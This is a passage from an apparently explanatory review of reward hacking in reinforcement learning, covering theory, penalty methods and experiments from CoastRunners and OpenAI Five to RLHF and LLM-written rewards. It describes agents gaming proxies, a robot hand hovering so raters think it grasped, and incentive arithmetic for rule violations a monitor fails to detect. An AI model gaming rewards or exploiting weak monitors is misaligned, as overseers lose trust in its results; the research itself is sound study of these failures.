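If the agent in the illustration faces the same choice repeatedly, (1 − γ) times the ratio of the two ranges equals 1. To keep regret below 0.5, the average error must then be below 0.001 × 0.5/√2, or about 0.00035. The model's error of 0.01 is about 28 times that limit. A language model can write so many different texts that the rarest has a share of practically zero, so a reward model must be almost perfect to meet the condition.

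If the designers fix ε in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L uses only state-action pairs that together make up less than ε of the data, because a reward model can overrate those pairs and be right about all the others. If more than 1/ε policies have regret of at least L and no state-action pairs in common, every distribution is unsafe, because at least one policy's pairs must make up less than ε of the data. For ε = 0.01, 101 such policies are enough.

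In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The chatbot could give the explanation in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. However large the training set is, some harmful style will be rare in it, and the reward model may overrate that style without noticeably increasing its average error. Language model training commonly adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy, but Fluri and colleagues prove a similar negative result with such a penalty, though the bad behaviour then has to be even rarer.

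These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model fits it, even if no real training run would produce that model. Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice arise this way. Experiments have measured real performance falling as training against a reward model continues, but the fall alone is not enough to identify the cause.

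### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy reward, whether learned or written by hand. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Training that moves from the better policy to the worse one would then increase the proxy reward. An unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal when one is better, but it never reverses their order.

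The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

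Even this second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, it earns an average of 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. If it always cleans only the attic, it earns 1 under both, so it scores higher under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

By the theorem, when the agent can use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This is because a policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which a change in these visit counts raises the return fastest. A random policy's visit counts can shift slightly in any direction the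 environment allows. Unless the directions for the two rewards coincide, some small shift raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, since small shifts are still possible among them. A language model gives every token some probability, so its policies are random in the required sense, but a network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every random policy.

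When the set of policies is finite, such as all deterministic policies in a finite task, useful unhackable proxies can exist. One way to construct one is to change the true reward gradually until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. At that point the two policies tie, so the resulting proxy no longer distinguishes between them, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem, which stated that such a proxy exists for any finite list with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts. The visit counts must also not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, for example, a reward can only match the true ranking, reverse it or score both policies equally. The correction doesn't change the main conclusions.

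*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the result for random policies to errors in a model of the environment. If an agent trains in a simulator that does not rank policies exactly as the real environment does, and neither the simulator nor the environment ranks all policies equally, then the simulator ranks at least two policies in the opposite order from the environment, even though the reward is correct. For errors of this kind, restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative.

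Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict, perhaps too strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find either policy. The definition also counts harmless cases. For example, a proxy for washing dishes gives a low score to a robot that solves climate change instead, but training is very unlikely to produce that robot. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice. Still, the theorem means that safety has to come from something other than the proxy, such as limits on the policies available or on how far training goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

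### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that designers choose a proxy that tracks the goal under some ordinary behaviour they have in mind. For example, traffic planners might use average speed as a proxy for short journeys, because the two are correlated among human drivers. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

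The definition is relative to a base policy, such as human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if its rewards have a correlation of r > 0 with the true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. A proxy can therefore count as reasonable even if its rewards are badly wrong for behaviour that the base policy never shows.

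They then prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. To compute it, we divide the share of time the new policy spends on each state-action pair by the base policy's share, average this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. For example, if r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.8, and χ² is 4, then the true gain is at least (1.8 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.75.

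The bound suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a weaker penalty when the correlation is higher. Language-model training currently penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of the ratio. χ² grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy favours actions that are rarer under the base policy. A policy that always takes an action the base policy takes 10 per cent of the time has a χ² of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3. If the base policy takes the action only 0.1 per cent of the time, χ² rises to 999 and the KL divergence to 6.9.

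In the earlier illustration, the learned reward overrates a rare action and has a correlation of 0.84 with the true reward. Suppose the base policy is the data distribution, which earns 0.50 on average. Without a penalty, the trained policy always takes the rare action and earns a true reward of 0. With the chi-squared penalty at the strength the theorem recommends, the best policy takes the rare action about 7 per cent of the time and good actions otherwise, for a true reward of 0.93. With a KL penalty, no strength gives a true reward above about 0.57, because a penalty strong enough to limit the rare action also keeps the policy taking useless actions.

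Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the situations that a policy reaches, not only its choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that works through many turns. For such agents, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on individual choices generally cannot guarantee any improvement in true return.

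They tested the penalties in the traffic and glucose simulations and in three other environments. One was a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignored the political cost of lockdowns. In another, a language model was trained against a small reward model and judged by a larger one. The third was a grid in which a robot could make all the tomatoes appear watered by standing in a sprinkler. They estimated how far a policy had moved from the base policy by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength.

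| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions reached | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
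| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five environments. The chi-squared penalty beat the usual KL penalty in each of them, but for the language model the margin was very small, less than the variation among the KL runs. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the states reached did better still, at −10.24. The best penalty strength was chosen using the true reward, so a designer without access to that reward could not have made the same selection. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the right-hand side of the bound is above zero, and sometimes the base policy is the only policy it can certify as safe.

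### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

A penalty keeps the agent away from behaviour that the proxy misjudges. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead correct the proxy for that behaviour. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction g at each step. An agent trains on the current reward, people compare its rollouts with those of a reference policy, the comparisons are used to update g, and the cycle repeats. The new data therefore cover behaviour that the current reward encourages, which the original data may have barely covered.

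Many corrections would fit the same comparisons, so the training objective favours small, cautious ones. When the proxy already ranks a pair of rollouts correctly, the objective keeps g close to zero on both. When the proxy ranks them wrongly, the objective keeps g close to zero on the better rollout, so the correction mostly lowers the worse one's score. In the example of the overrated action, a few comparisons would lower that action's score from 10 and leave the accurate scores unchanged.

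Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the same traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. By the end of training, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. It eventually outperformed the reference policy in every task. The researchers also prove that, under strong assumptions such as error-free comparisons, the agent performs at least as well as the reference policy once its policy stops changing between cycles.

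In these experiments, a program rather than people generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, so the results don't show how PBRR would cope with systematic mistakes in human judgement. In the glucose task, performance fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained for longer on the repaired reward, which suggests that the reward still had some exploitable errors.

### When feedback mixes ends with means

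Human judgements can be systematically misleading even when people know exactly what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant might conclude that she enjoys vegetables more, but she dislikes them and eats them for her health. In reinforcement learning terms, her choice reflects the value of eating vegetables, which includes the benefits she expects later, and the assistant has mistaken that value for the immediate reward.

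A learner makes this mistake if people judge an unfinished piece of behaviour partly by where it is likely to lead. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same state and prefer the one that reaches the more promising state, but the standard method assumes they are comparing only the rewards collected so far. Given unlimited comparisons of this kind that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function V\* plus a constant. With longer pieces of behaviour, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

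Such a reward already contains shaping, but not in the safe, potential-based form. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent when V\* increases and penalizes it when V\* decreases, whereas the learned reward gives the agent the full V\*(s) for every step it spends in s.

Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do in a task with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. From the common state, the agent can try to reach the instrumental goal, which succeeds with a small probability ε. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state. The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step.

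With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. The table sets the value of the common state to zero, which does not change the ranking of policies.

| Reward used in training | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average when always moving on | Average when staying at the instrumental goal |
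|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| Value | 0 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 |
| 85% true reward, 15% value | 0 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 |

The instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal is one step away. If the agent trains on value as its reward, it stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets the lowest possible average true reward. The same happens with a mixed reward that is only 15 per cent value, since the threshold in this example is about 13 per cent. Increasing M and reducing ε can bring the threshold arbitrarily close to zero.

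A task is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can remain in states with low reward but high value. Marklund and colleagues find this pattern in earlier experiments with learned rewards for Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that had to climb a ladder on its way to a key stayed at the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive hand-washing. Its learned reward favours sessions in which the patient abstains briefly, and a cured patient needs no more sessions, so the therapist keeps repeating short exercises.

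Given the single-step comparisons described above, a learned reward can equal value plus a constant in any task with finitely many states. The proofs of severe damage cover only the three-state task and assume that the value mixed into the reward is the true value. The kind of feedback also matters. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues (2024) showed that the best policy remains optimal if people rate how good each action is compared with the best one available. Such ratings are zero for the best action and negative for all others, as under potential-based shaping with Φ = V\*. But agents trained on learned approximations of these ratings still did poorly in several tasks. Comparing finished rollouts avoids confusing reward with value, because no future reward is left to anticipate, but it loses the step-by-step information that makes dense feedback attractive.

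### Penalties for detected violations

Designers sometimes add a reward term to change which policy is best. For example, they may subtract a penalty whenever a monitor, such as a trained classifier or a judge, detects that an agent has broken a rule. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive this creates. Because the agent loses some of its reward for success only when the monitor detects a violation, training favours breaking the rule whenever doing so earns more reward on average, after penalties.

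Suppose success is worth S, the penalty is P, and the monitor detects a share d of violations. Let p be the chance of success within the rules and q the chance outside them. Breaking the rules then pays if

qS − dP > pS, or d < (q − p)S/P

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reward for success is 10 and the penalty for a detected violation is 20. An agent has a 20 per cent chance of success if it keeps to the rules and an 80 per cent chance if it breaks them. Its average reward is then 2 for keeping to the rules and 8 − 20d for breaking them, where d is the fraction of violations the monitor detects. Breaking the rules gives the higher average reward unless the monitor detects at least 30 per cent of violations.

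Economists have long applied this reasoning to crime. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) traces the formal version to Gary Becker's 1968 work, in which rational people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain from breaking it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to a language model that gains from giving persuasive but incorrect answers and an auditor that may catch it doing so.

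False alarms raise the detection rate a monitor needs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a standard penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer and a monitor threshold that allows a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In the illustration, with a penalty of 10 and no false alarms, the monitor would have to detect more than 60 per cent of violations. If it also wrongly penalised 5 per cent of honest attempts, those attempts would earn 1.5 on average instead of 2, and the monitor would have to detect more than 65 per cent of violations. In general, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate must exceed (q − p)S/P. A heavier penalty reduces the required difference but never to zero, so no penalty works if the monitor flags honest work as often as violations.

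Baum argues that such training encourages an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what the designers want. This claim is stronger than the inequality, which shows only which behaviour gets more reward. An agent that never tries breaking the rules during training won't learn that doing so gets more reward, and one that has learned to respect them for other reasons may keep following them.

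*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) makes the related point that a penalty only subtracts from the reward for breaking a rule, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. If success in the illustration were worth 50 instead of 10 and the penalty stayed at 20, an agent that broke the rules would average a reward of 20 even if the monitor caught every violation, while an agent that followed them would average 10.

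## Experiments in games and robotics: rewards written by people and by models

Games and simulated robots make it easy to check a reward against the outcome its designers wanted, because the simulator records both. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, the boat-race agent mentioned earlier. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for getting around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

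DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That explains the circling, but the agent also got no reward for finishing. If OpenAI had turned the points into a potential, every route would have earned the same total, so the agent would have had no incentive to circle but still no incentive to finish.

### The hand-written reward of OpenAI Five

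In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's main building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 actions per hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that trained for ten months by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public. Its designers wrote the reward at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. The table lists some of the reward's terms.

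| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | Hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | Hero |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | Hero |

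The designers penalised killing an enemy to reduce the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience. Berner and colleagues say they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, without its guarantee. The health term comes close, since a hero that loses health loses the reward again, but the gold term doesn't, because a hero keeps the reward after spending or losing the gold.

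The trainer then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one team's gain was the other's loss. Because heroes grow much stronger during a game, late events would otherwise have dominated training. The trainer therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 45 minutes, destroying a barracks was worth about 0.6, while a win was still worth 5.

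A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how much the heroes shared. If hero i earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

If one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, τ = 0.3 gives the first hero 0.76 and the others 0.06 each, while τ = 1 gives all five 0.2. Full sharing matches the real goal, because the team wins or loses together, but a hero then has more trouble learning which of its actions helped. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In smaller test runs, agents with τ = 0 improved fastest at first, but agents with τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 soon overtook them.

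Berner and colleagues also trained an agent on wins and losses alone. On their skill scale, random play rates 0, a scripted program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. The agent trained without shaping reached 155, which surprised them, but it learned far more slowly than one trained with the shaped reward. It coordinated fights late in the game but played the opening less well. This was a single small run with a much longer planning horizon (one hour instead of three minutes), so it doesn't show how skilled an agent could have become with sparse reward and the full training budget.

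Even in this successful system, the shaped reward did not always rise with the win rate. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55 per cent against the unmodified version. The shaped reward stayed roughly the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never found the improvement. Some of the shaping may also have been unnecessary. The designers added the penalty for being in the wrong part of the map because all five heroes had started to move as a group, but the penalty made little difference in a later test.

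### How experts design rewards

OpenAI's designers were content with their first attempt, but most designers keep adjusting theirs. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

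Booth and colleagues first trained agents that learned a table of Q-values on 5,196 such reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the true score that the agents accumulated during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. The rankings hardly agreed, so how well a reward function worked depended on the setting. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rank correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 rewards written by experts, five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth had a correlation of 0.25.

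One of the rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it averaged a true score of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. With only ten runs per reward, chance probably explains part of the low correlations, but it cannot explain this gap. A reward that works well in one experiment may therefore be fitted to that experiment's algorithm and settings, which would put a rival algorithm tested on the same reward at a disadvantage.

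Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, work on the task for an hour. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received a bonus. Every available algorithm could learn directly from the true score, yet 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward.

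Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing its best policy. That policy solved the task for 83 per cent of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners, so the other 53 per cent had in effect specified a different task.

Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that produced a score of 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that produced 1,031. This test is fairly strict, because the better result could come from an algorithm the participant had not chosen.

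Participants who defined the task wrongly did so mainly because they judged each situation separately. While choosing their numbers, 83 per cent of participants ranked the four situations from worst to best, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for the whole game, even though the order seems reasonable, since a thirsty agent can't eat.

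A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent gets thirsty after five meals. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way there and 5 for the meals, then loses 9 on the way back because it is hungry and thirsty. The trip totals −1.3 over 23 steps, while drinking for 23 steps earns up to 6.9. The participant had rated how promising each situation was and gave the agent that rating as a reward on every step. The ratings would have been a good basis for a potential instead. Marklund and colleagues' agent, which stayed at the instrumental goal forever, had the same problem with a learned reward.

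Differences in shaping also make it harder for agents to cooperate. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) paired agents with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a cooking game where players score by delivering dishes. The partners had the same goal but different bonuses for actions such as filling a pot or standing near the soup. In one kitchen, ten policies that had trained with the same bonuses and voted on each action scored 67 with these partners, while ten trained with deliberately varied bonuses scored 131.

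### Rewards learned from people's comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward with a learned one. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model to the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, assuming that 10 per cent of answers were random. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the model's current scores, and the next clips were taken from its latest behaviour.

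On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, generated by a program from the true reward, it did slightly better than the agent trained on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. Mixing reward with value in this way can be ruinous in theory, but it apparently helped here.

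Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, but people favoured any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their comparisons beat one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

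The method also works for goals that are hard to write down. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and that the resulting flip was less elegant.

Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Some agents playing Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps with this problem.

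New comparisons do not help if people misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes training a robot hand to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts on video. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, where on video it looked like a successful grasp. Each approving judgement increased the reward for this behaviour. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

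In all these experiments the agent and the reward model developed together, so good final behaviour does not prove that the reward is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore froze the finished reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch. Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons generated from the true reward. They varied how long the original agent trained while the reward model was learning, up to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse.

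A likely reason is that a well-trained agent mostly runs well, so nearly all the comparisons are between good clips. The reward model then learns little about the clumsy movements an agent makes early in training, and it guides a new agent poorly. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and a similar experiment in a small grid did not show the effect.

A second grid, with two rooms, showed the problem more clearly. The original agents spent most of their time in the rewarding room, so the reward model had little data on the other one and sometimes gave high scores to worthless places there. Some new agents went to those places and earned almost nothing, a small-scale case of the error-regret mismatch described earlier. Averaging five reward models, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons, lowered these mistaken scores, and every new agent then did at least as well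 as the original one. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so a designer who tested only those would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the same check on the rewards they had repaired with human-style comparisons. New agents came close to the best possible performance in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. To avoid the decline described earlier for the glucose task, the researchers recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair.

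### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as program code, which people can read and edit. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, a new agent trained on each, and the task's built-in fitness function scored the results. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a record of how the values of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. With five rounds per search and five searches, each task took up to 400 training runs.

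On 24 of 29 tasks involving ten kinds of robot, the resulting rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. When GPT-4 was given only the fitness scores, without the record of individual reward terms, performance on nine of the tasks fell by an average of 28.6 per cent. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that correlated negatively performed much better than the human ones. In a further experiment, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen after first practising turning it to random positions.

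Eureka automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied. It selects each reward by the results of training with one algorithm at fixed settings. Those settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which makes the comparison harder for Eureka, but its rewards could still do badly with a different algorithm.

Eureka also needs someone to supply the fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. Ma and colleagues replaced the fitness score with written comments from a person who watched a humanoid robot run. The robot ended up slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 other people preferred its steadier gait.

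Later work has given this critic's role to models. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes extensions of Eureka from 2025 that used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to filter out unsafe candidates, or that added a score for how well images matched the instructions. In the paper's own system, GPT-5 divides an instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards. After training, GPT-5 examines videos of each agent, scores every subtask from 0 to 1, explains each score, and uses the explanations to revise the reward.

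In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Under Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target, which the fitness function counted as a success. Under the new system's reward, it pushed the package as instructed. Across four humanoid tasks, the two methods had similar success rates, but the new one followed the instructions more closely. On 12 tabletop tasks, both did well, but only the new system learned to plug in a charger.

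Another language model, GPT-4.1, measured instruction-following by rating five videos of each agent. The new system had already selected its rewards using similar ratings, so the test favoured it to some extent. A behaviour that only looked right on video, like the robot hand's, could also pass both the selection and the test.

By October 2026, researchers were using Eureka's procedure as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs it with GPT-6 Astra, which also builds the task environment and evaluator that Eureka took as given. The search is limited to two rounds of two candidates to match the training budget of the other methods. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning by having a language model rewrite the robot's control program after each trial. This uses far fewer resources, but peak performance is lower on tasks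 that benefit from large amounts of training.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

All of these generated rewards can change the best policy, as any plain bonus can. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid this by turning a model's judgements into a potential. A vision-language model receives two camera images from the agent's experience and a short description of the goal. It answers which image is closer to the goal, or that it has no preference. A separate network learns from these answers, again through the Bradley-Terry formula, to give each image a score r(s). The potential is then

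Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^−r(s))

and zero in terminal states. It always stays below 0.9, while reaching the goal earns 1, so a step that reaches the goal has a positive reward even after the agent gives back its potential. The network keeps learning during training. After each update, the trainer recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored experience.

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven tasks for a simulated robot arm, four with a single object on a table and three in a cluttered kitchen. Each task's own reward was 1 for every step the object was in its goal position. The judges were small open models with 8 or 16 billion parameters. They also tested RL-VLM-F, an existing method that uses the learned score directly as a reward, and added the task's own reward to that score. The table shows how often the judge was right and how each method compared with the task reward alone. Always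 choosing the same image would be right 49.5 per cent of the time.

| Task | Correct judgements | Score used as a potential | Score used directly as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Faster | Faster |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster, also than a hand-written dense reward | Interfered with learning |
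| Open window | 54.7% | Faster | Faster |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly faster | Could fall below the task reward alone |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster | Could fall below the task reward alone |

The judge for the table tasks was biased towards the second image, choosing it at least 80 per cent of the time. Because the trainer showed the images in random order, much of this bias averaged out. Agents learned more slowly and less reliably in the kitchen than at the table, even though the judgements were better, so task difficulty also mattered. Each result comes from only five runs.

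To isolate the effect of wrong judgements, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge in the door task with a program that was right a fixed share of the time, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Learning clearly sped up once at least 60 per cent of the judgements were correct. Below 50 per cent, the potential pointed away from the goal, and agents at first did worse than with the task reward alone. Even when every judgement was wrong, agents eventually learned to open the door and ended up ahead of those without shaping, perhaps because the shaping made them explore more. The shaping theorem alone does not guarantee this recovery within a given amount of training.

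### From simulators to language-model agents

Several of these experiments were possible only because the simulator supplied the true return. Booth and colleagues could compute the best policy for every submitted reward, and Müller and Kudenko could set the judge's accuracy to any level. There is no true return for a research report written by a language-model agent, so researchers can check a new reward model or judge only against other judgements.

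The agents also began with random behaviour, so a large part of the benefit of shaping came from helping them reach the goal for the first time. A language model has already learned from text and examples, so it may solve some of its training tasks from the start. Its early behaviour is also closer than an untrained robot's to the behaviour a reward model is trained on, which could make relearning failures less common. But reward models may still be unreliable on the responses they score highest, which training makes more frequent. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which a reward model predicted people's preferences less accurately for those responses.

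The experiments also differ in how much training they used. The first experiment by Booth and colleagues required more than 50,000 training runs for each setting, and Eureka used hundreds per task. Berner and colleagues worked at a much larger scale and did not have the resources to repeat every experiment, so they tested most variations in smaller runs that covered only the early part of training. Experiments on large language-model agents face the same constraint.

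## Experiments with language-model agents: rewarding progress a program can check

A language model can solve some tasks before reinforcement learning starts, but on long tasks it may succeed so rarely that an outcome reward teaches it almost nothing. GRPO compares each rollout with the others of the same task, so when all of them fail, every advantage is zero. If an agent passes a task with probability p and a group contains G independent rollouts, the chance that the whole group fails is

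(1 − p)^G

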